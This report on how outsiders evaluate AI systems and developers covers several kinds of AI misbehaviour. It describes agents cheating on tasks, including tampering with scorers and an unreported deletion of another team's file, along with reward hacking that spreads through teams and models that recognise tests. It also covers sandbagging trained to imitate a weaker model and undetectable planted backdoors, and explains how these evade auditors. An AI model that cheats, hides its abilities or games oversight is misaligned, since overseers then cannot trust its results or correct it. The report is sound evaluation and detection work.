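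Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

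GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. For Opus 5.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, but the order of the models with the lowest rates is much less certain.

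These results support existence claims, since every model with a rate above zero cheated at least once. They also support rate claims about these 25 scenarios. They don't show why the models differ or how their developers trained them. Even an overall rate as low as 0.8% can hide a serious weakness, because an agent would get that score if it cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The 20% rate would matter to anyone planning to use the agent for similar work. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can look for such cases.

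Evaluators also have to decide which runs count as cheating, often with the help of another model. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor that read each agent's reasoning and actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its results with cheats that people had found. Because the monitor could still miss some cheats, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. False alarms, however, inflate the measured rate. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 1% of the honest runs, the measured rate will be about 1.9%, nearly double the true one.

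### Why a failure rate belongs to the test

A failure rate is an average over the tasks in the test, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A fails on 1% of simple tasks and 30% of hard ones, while model B fails on 3% and 10%. In a test with equal numbers of each, A fails 15.5% of the time and B 6.5%. For a customer whose tasks are 95% simple, A fails about 2.5% of the time and B about 3.4%, so A is the better choice even though it did worse in the test.

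Gray Swan's rates have the same limitation. An agent can cheat only when a task leaves room for it, and such tasks are probably more common in a test of cheating than in ordinary office work. So the 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't mean that it cheats on most of its users' requests. Separate rates for each type of task are more useful than the average because readers can weight them to match their own work.

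Small changes to a task can greatly affect how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple measures to close off the shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%. According to the abstract, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

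An outsider can sometimes establish what causes a model's behaviour by changing the wording of a prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then linked the phrase to a definition that limited it to what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of the next five attempts. Chance would almost never produce a split like that, so the definition almost certainly caused the change. Five clean attempts are weak evidence about the new rate, though, because they are still consistent with a cheating rate of up to 45%.

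Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. An evaluator who tests agents only one at a time could badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

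### One right answer and consistently right answers

Most benchmarks give a model credit for each right answer, which is weak evidence of whether it would get the same question right again. Suppose a model scores 97%. If it always answers the same 97 of 100 questions correctly, a user can learn which ones to avoid. If instead it has an independent 97% chance of being right each time it answers any question, it will answer a given question correctly four times in a row only 89% of the time, and 16 times in a row only 61% of the time.

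Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing an original question and close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. All five scored 100% on a measure that gave credit for success within four tries, so they evidently had the ability but didn't always use it.

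Like the Gray Swan results, these support existence and rate claims. The existence claims cover both abilities and lapses, and the lapses disprove any claim that a leading model never fails at simple tasks. The rates apply only to this exam, which matters because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. This excluded simple questions that all five models answered reliably, so the leading models would probably do better on simple questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a company that only processes text should expect a lower rate of lapses than the exam's average.

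Most of the researchers behind Humanity's First Exam work at Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models tested. But a competitor's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on the consistency measure, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers released about a fifth of the prompts, and anyone with an API key can repeat that part of the exam.

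### Comparing two products

A difference between two products is easier to establish if both get the same questions. Suppose product A scores 93% on a 1,000-question test and product B scores 91%. If each had answered its own random set of questions, the two-point gap would be about 1.65 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. But suppose they answered the same questions, and both were right on 880, both were wrong on 40, only A was right on 50, and only B was right on 30. The 920 questions on which they agreed give no evidence about which is better, so only the other 80 matter. If the products were equally good, A should win about 40 of these. It won 50, which is about 2.2 standard errors above 40 and passes the threshold.

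Long league tables need more caution because they involve many comparisons. A table of 20 models contains 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still show a difference in nine or ten of them on average. An evaluator who decides in advance which pairs to compare, or sets a stricter threshold, can avoid most of these false findings.

Even a real difference between two products may come from something other than their models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a harness can matter, and two chat products also differ in their hidden instructions and filters. Someone choosing between the products can ignore the cause of the difference, because they will get the model and everything around it. An evaluator who wants to say that one model is better than another has to keep everything else the same, which the public interface may not allow.

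### Comparing groups of users

To test whether a system treats groups of users differently, an evaluator can use the method from Transluce's experiment and change only a detail such as the user's name, age or dialect. The evaluator can then compare each pair of replies and count how often the advice changes in each direction. It is harder to say what the detail stands for, since a first name can suggest a person's class and age as well as their ethnic group. The test also misses differences that arise because real users in the two groups ask different things, or because the service remembers their earlier conversations.

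When the input is a photograph or a voice recording, the evaluator usually can't change just one detail and has to collect examples from each group instead. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of this kind, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Without help from inside the companies, they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each person by sex and skin type, and sent the photographs to each program.

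The programs' overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, hid large differences between groups. No program had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's figure was only about six points either way. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on roughly 385 lighter-skinned men, which by the 3/*n* rule still allows an error rate of up to 0.8%, but that uncertainty is very small compared with the 20-point gap between the two groups.

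All three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, about 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. They used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to pictures taken in poor light or from an odd angle. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that public criticism pushed the other three companies to improve, although Amazon and Kairos may also have improved since the first audit, which didn't test them.

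## When a system behaves differently under test

Measurements made through the public interface show how a system behaves in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Outsiders proved without Volkswagen's help that its diesel cars behaved differently under test, but it took regulators, and later researchers with access to the cars' software, to establish why.

### Volkswagen on the road and in the laboratory

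American regulators measure a car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. Because the profile is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but every manufacturer also knows exactly what the test involves.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had seen reports of European diesels that passed such tests but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. It hired West Virginia University for about $69,000 to check diesels sold in the United States, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre.

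*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the university's tests. The researchers rented two cars from separate agencies and got a third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare them. They checked the cars for fault codes, installed portable measuring equipment and drove them through three Californian cities and up a mountain road. California's regulator also put Vehicles A and B through the official laboratory test. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The table gives average emissions in grams per kilometre, with multiples of the limit in brackets.

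| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

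Vehicles A and B passed easily in the laboratory and far exceeded the limit on every road route. The researchers also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

The obvious errors can't explain this. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides than warm ones, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so emissions should have been lower on the road. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's own instruments, the readings for Vehicle B differed by less than 20%, while its emissions on every route in the table were more than 20 times its laboratory emissions. Vehicle C shows that a diesel could come close to the limit in normal driving. But even Vehicle C emitted nearly ten times the limit on the mountain road, so hard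 driving alone can raise emissions a great deal. Researchers who had tested only on the mountain would have found high emissions from all three cars and had little reason to suspect two of them in particular.

The tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues suggested several innocent explanations. The cleaning cycle of Vehicle A's soot filter might have interfered with its nitrogen oxide trap. Vehicle B might have had a catalyst that was too small, or might have injected too little cleaning fluid to make refills less frequent. The researchers took the laboratory results to confirm that both cars "were operating as intended". Their report named no makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later attributed the results for A and B to Volkswagens. The third car was a BMW, according to the Congressional Research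 Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016).

The researchers could not make Volkswagen explain the results, but the regulators could, because nobody can sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that a voluntary recall could fix. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the company admitted the cheating only when it became clear that the agencies would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The California Air Resources Board announced the admission in September 2015 in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. About 482,000 cars in the United States contained a "defeat device", software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to crimes including obstruction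 of justice for destroying documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. Even an investigator with legal powers may therefore find some records destroyed.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how the software worked. If a car started at normal temperatures and air pressure, the software treated it as being under test. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time that had passed. The software held up to seven distance-time profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the car no longer fit any of them, the software switched to its normal driving mode, which changed the fuel injection and the recirculation of exhaust gas. Early versions had no such profiles, and later ones had more and more. If a regulator responds to cheating by publishing another standard test, the manufacturer may therefore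 just add another profile.

The researchers took the software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars, and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions. They also found a simpler mechanism in a Fiat 500X, which began to clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often about 27 minutes after the engine started. The European laboratory test lasts less than 20 minutes, so a tester could have exposed this by leaving the engine running. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published their findings.

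An AI product could behave differently under test because its developer prepared it for the test, because the model recognises the test and behaves better, or because the model hides what it can do. Outsiders can sometimes prove that the behaviour differs, but they cannot download a closed model's weights to find the cause.

### When the developer prepares for the test

A developer that already has a test's questions can game it without software as elaborate as Volkswagen's. Once someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, they can end up in a model's training data, sometimes by accident, and the model may then answer from memory.

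To check whether a model was trained on a test's published questions, an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind. Suppose the model answers 90% of 500 published questions correctly but only 78% of 500 new ones. The gap is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it, but the new questions may simply be harder. The evaluator can test this by giving both sets to an older model trained before the questions were published. If that model scores about 60% on each set, the sets are about equally hard, and the newer model was probably trained on the published questions or close copies. This doesn't show whether the developer included them in the training data on purpose.

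A developer can also give known testers special treatment, such as a stricter filter or more computing power for each answer. The customised Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena was at least visible on a public leaderboard. Special treatment of a particular account is harder to notice because the evaluator sees only the answers that account receives.

A company can make an unfair system look fair by altering the answers it gives an auditor, a practice researchers call fair-washing. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues first used the term, in *Fairwashing* (2019), for misleading explanations of a model's decisions. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 500 applications from men and 500 from women with equivalent finances. The lender's model would approve 300 of the men and 225 of the women. If the lender recognises the auditor's applications and changes 75 of the women's refusals to approvals, the auditor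 sees a 60% approval rate for both groups. Outside the audit, the lender still approves only 45% of women with the same finances.

Submitting more applications through the same account would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Comparing the audit results with decisions the lender sent to real applicants would help more. An auditor who independently knows some of the correct answers can also catch some of the alterations.

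### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise a test even if its developer wants an honest result. Test scenarios are often too tidy, with a conveniently placed secret file or a company with only three employees. Training data also includes many papers about how researchers test models.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In Anthropic's tests, the model also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*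 (November 2026).

The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, because it might have suspected a test and still done what it would have done anyway. To interpret the figure, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so in 96% of ordinary conversations too, the suspicion can't help it distinguish tests from real use. A low figure wouldn't prove that a model hadn't recognised the test, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Outsiders who can't see a model's raw reasoning can't produce such a figure.

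When a model can recognize tests, it is mainly the good results that become weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its failure rate in those situations is 3/120, or one in 40. Even this may be too optimistic, since the scenarios that didn't arouse suspicion may have been unusually simple. This worst case may not apply to a given model, but a clean record can't rule it out.

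Bad results are stronger evidence than good ones when an agent suspects it is being tested. If it deletes a user's files during the test, a developer's claim that it never does so is wrong. The agent may have been more reckless because it thought nothing real was at stake, in which case the failure rate will be higher in the test than in real use. But an agent that is reckless in simulations could also mistake a real server for a simulated one and be reckless there too.

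### When the model hides its ability

A model might get a reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous abilities by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but found no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That evidence is now about a year old, and a model that sandbagged well would leave few signs of it.

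In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. The researchers, from the institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

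In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team had 40 person-hours and missed one sandbagger. The final game had two phases:

- In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models.
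- In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models, using up to 16 correct answers for each test. It classified two of the five correctly.

The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real, weaker model. Their wrong answers looked like the mistakes of a model trying its best, while the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes did better and correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the testers struggled to tell which probe results to trust.

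Retraining on just one correct example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on it. Examples from other tests did not work. But the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable the model is can still retrain it and use the higher score, without deciding whether the lower one was deceptive.

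The scores of one and two out of five are weak evidence about how well evaluators do in general. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike many real tasks. Real sandbagging may also be easier or harder to detect than these results suggest. These models didn't need to reason about when to underperform, and a model that did might reveal its sandbagging in that reasoning. But a model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goals might resist retraining better than a model with a password.

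Retraining is the most useful method but also the hardest to get, because an outside evaluator can retrain a closed model only if the developer offers this, either as a product or by special agreement. Without retraining, a low score from a closed model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A better team might have won the auditing game. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are some backdoors no team could detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

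"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as a few cents on the loan amount, always gets it approved. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

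An honest training method returns a classifier *h*, which sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. A dishonest method returns a different classifier, *g*, and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input *x* and quickly find a very similar input *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). This backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

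The black-box result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a step that checks whether the least significant digits of an input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model changes its answer. A tester who found even one input on which the original and altered models disagreed would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Seeing inputs that trigger the change doesn't help the tester make new ones. The theorem does not guarantee that the extra step would stay hidden from someone who can read the model's weights.

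The white-box results are stronger but cover only two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer and random weights. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has all the weights and training data can't efficiently detect this. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the neural network assumes the same about sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

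Published results from 2026 do not appear to undermine these assumptions. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The backdoor proof relies on general lattices, which lack that structure, and quasi-polynomial time is still longer than polynomial time. The faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) isn't polynomial either. Breaking one signature scheme would not overturn the black-box result, because a dishonest trainer could use another. Anthropic and OpenAI have also found cryptographic weaknesses that they have not published, and outsiders can't yet check what those affect.

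The theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor deliberately and competently. They don't show that any commercial model has a backdoor or that ordinary training produces one, and the white-box results don't extend to large language models. A carelessly planted backdoor may be easy to find. A tester may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can work if the tester knows roughly how large the secret changes are, though a trainer who knows about the noise can plan for it. Further training is less reliable because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. An outsider with black-box access therefore can't certify that a model has no backdoor, however many requests they send.

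### What an outsider can still do

Unannounced tests help against a developer that treats known testers differently. The evaluator can use ordinary accounts, vary the timing and depart from the published procedure. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the agency announced on September 25, 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen, that it would screen for defeat devices from then on. The agency tested all the 2015 and 2016 diesel passenger models sold in the country, the Congressional Research Service reports, and by early November it had accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in larger engines too. But a model may still recognise a test by its content, even if the evaluator uses an anonymous account.

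Private test questions can leak once an evaluator uses them, because questions sent to a closed model reach the developer's servers and the developer may keep a copy. Double-blind evaluation can avoid this but needs the developer's agreement. An evaluator working alone can keep some questions in reserve and replace, say, a fifth of the set in each round. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. Rotation does little to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, because the new questions still look like test questions.

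Tasks copied from real use are harder to recognise as tests. With permission, an evaluator can use a company's actual support requests or programming tasks and keep the typos, irrelevant files and half-finished work that invented scenarios tend to lack. To check whether the tests still stand out, they can mix 100 real transcripts with 100 test transcripts and have a strong model sort them. A score of 110 out of 200 is consistent with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of about 60%. The model under test may still detect clues that the sorting model missed.

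Evaluators can also use such tasks to make a comparison like the one between road and laboratory. They give the model two versions of each task, one with an obvious sign of a test, such as a folder named "evaluation". Suppose the model breaks a rule in four of 200 independent tasks with the sign and 18 of 200 without it. The difference is about three standard errors, so the sign very probably changed the model's behaviour. As with the cars, this shows a discrepancy but not what inside the system produced it. If the two rates are the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

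Records of real use don't come from a test, so they avoid the problem of a system recognizing that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) describes safety as depending on monitoring during use and investigating incidents, as well as on audits before release. Outsiders can collect conversations that users choose to share, court documents and published incident reports. These are good evidence that a failure happened but poor evidence of how often failures happen, since people are more likely to save a shocking answer than a dull one. They also reveal little about abilities that nobody has tried to use.

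The developer usually has the fullest records, but customers have some of their own. A hospital that uses a chatbot can have clinicians review a random sample of its conversations, subject to privacy rules. If they read 3,000 unrelated conversations and find no invented drug doses, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its conversations contain an invented dose that a clinician would notice. That limit applies only to this hospital's patients and the version of the chatbot they used, but it doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise a test.

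## Judging a company from public records

Tests and records of use show how a product behaves but reveal much less about how its developer trained it, protects the weights, uses unreleased models internally or decides that a model is safe to sell. An evaluator without inside access has to work these out from what the company publishes and from what courts, users and former employees make public.

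### How far to trust each source

The most important considerations in judging a statement are whether the person who made it knew the facts first-hand and what they would lose if it were false. The ratings below are rough because most sources are good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others.

| Source | Overall reliability | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Medium | tests the developer chose to report | tests it left out |
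| Safety framework | Low for conduct | what the company promised, and when | whether it kept the promise |
| Legally required disclosure | Medium to high | specific facts the law asks for | anything the law leaves vague |
| Securities filing | High for business facts | money, contracts, control | how likely a risk is |
| Court record | High after testing in court | findings, sworn testimony, internal documents | allegations in a complaint |
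| Victim's report | Medium | a failure, if the full conversation survives | failure rates, what the company knew |
| Departing staff | Medium | events they witnessed | practices elsewhere in the company |

System cards contain the most technical detail, but the developer chooses what goes in. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. The names of outside testers add little if the company keeps the terms of the work private. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4, gave the company no point for naming the organisations that tested the model before release, because it didn't disclose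 terms such as who controlled publication of the results.

A safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks. Many of its promises are hard to break because they say only that the company "may consider" an action. Companies can also withdraw promises, so evaluators need to keep dated copies of the frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

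Investors can sue over a material false statement in a securities filing, so the business facts in one deserve more trust than those in a blog post. Some of these facts bear on safety decisions. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

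The warnings in the filing are weaker evidence. They fill 90 pages (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), and one is about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company protects itself from lawsuits by listing whatever might go wrong, so a warning doesn't reveal how likely the company thinks the event is. The warnings are also written for investors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and Mowshowitz argues that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

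Court records can contain information that a company won't disclose. Anthropic told the transparency index's scorers that much of the information about its training data was proprietary. But in a June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is much weaker evidence than a judge's order, because it gives only one side's account and the case may settle before its claims are tested.

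A user who reports harm rarely knows whether the company had seen the problem before. A former employee might know, but may also have a grievance or a contract that forbids criticism. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The colleague's statement is notable because it came from someone with a job to lose, but both were giving opinions about the future. An evaluator would learn more about conduct from a specific statement that other records might confirm, such as a report that managers skipped a certain test in a certain week.

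### Checking a promise against a release

Stelling and colleagues compared two public records that bear on whether xAI publishes the results of its safety tests. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

An evaluator who wants to publish this finding should take four steps:

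1. Establish which version of the promise applied. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and xAI's final framework in August, so the evaluator has to quote the draft that was public at the time.
2. Decide what would have kept the promise. If the company promised only to share results with a regulator, the lack of a public document proves nothing.
3. Search the company's website, the launch announcement and archived copies from launch day.
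4. Ask the company, and check for later publication. A card that appeared a month afterwards would change "did not publish" to "published late".

xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version had no such thresholds. Public records establish this sequence, but not why xAI removed the thresholds.

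The two sources must also be independent. A news story that repeats a system card adds nothing to it, and two former employees who heard about the same meeting from the same colleague count as one source. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for part of its index, so agreement between their company ratings is partly repetition.

### Three company ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, rates companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, labour and computing that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. A company's score is the number of indicators it meets. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two team members independently scored each company, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300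 scores and settled the rest by discussion. All the companies could then respond to their draft scores, and this raised scores by 9.71 points on average. The mean final score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, such as risk assessment or governance. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averages the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averages the six results. Companies could answer a 35-question survey, and five of the nine did.

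This method lets experts use their judgement, but the grades hide a lot of detail. One grade for "current harms" covers benchmark scores, watermarking and military contracts. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. The letter grades also round scores down, so OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+.

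SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company or reader can dispute any score. The team doesn't mention a round of company replies, but it re-scored companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment. It discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

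The table below gives selected scores. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the published study's figures may be out of date.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (of 4.3) | SaferAI study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | not rated | not rated |
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
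| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) | not rated |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D−) | not rated |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 (F) | not rated |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| Z.ai | not rated | 0.88 (D−) | not rated |
| G42 | not rated | not rated | 24% |

DeepSeek is only three points behind OpenAI on transparency but far behind it on the AI Safety Index. Meta is slightly ahead of Google in SaferAI's study but well behind it on both transparency and the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at written commitments, and that Meta's were more explicit than Google's.

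### What a point for security measures

Indicator 56 of the transparency index gives a point to developers that disclose how they prevent theft of their models' weights. Anthropic got the point for Claude 4 because it had described, among other protections, limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that sensitive actions need two people.

The scoring rule gives a company the point if it discloses the specific steps it takes "or that none are implemented". A company that admitted leaving its weights unprotected would therefore score 1, higher than the 0 for a company with excellent security that published nothing about it. The indicator is designed to measure disclosure, so a reader who treats it as a measure of security will sometimes rank two companies in the wrong order.

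A rise in disclosure over time also doesn't establish that security has improved. Eight of the 13 companies got this point on the index, whereas an earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say that the index led some companies to make new disclosures. Those disclosures are useful, but the companies' security may not have changed. To find out, an evaluator would need something like a penetration test or a record of past breaches.

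A company can score well in SaferAI's ratings for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

### How weights reorder companies

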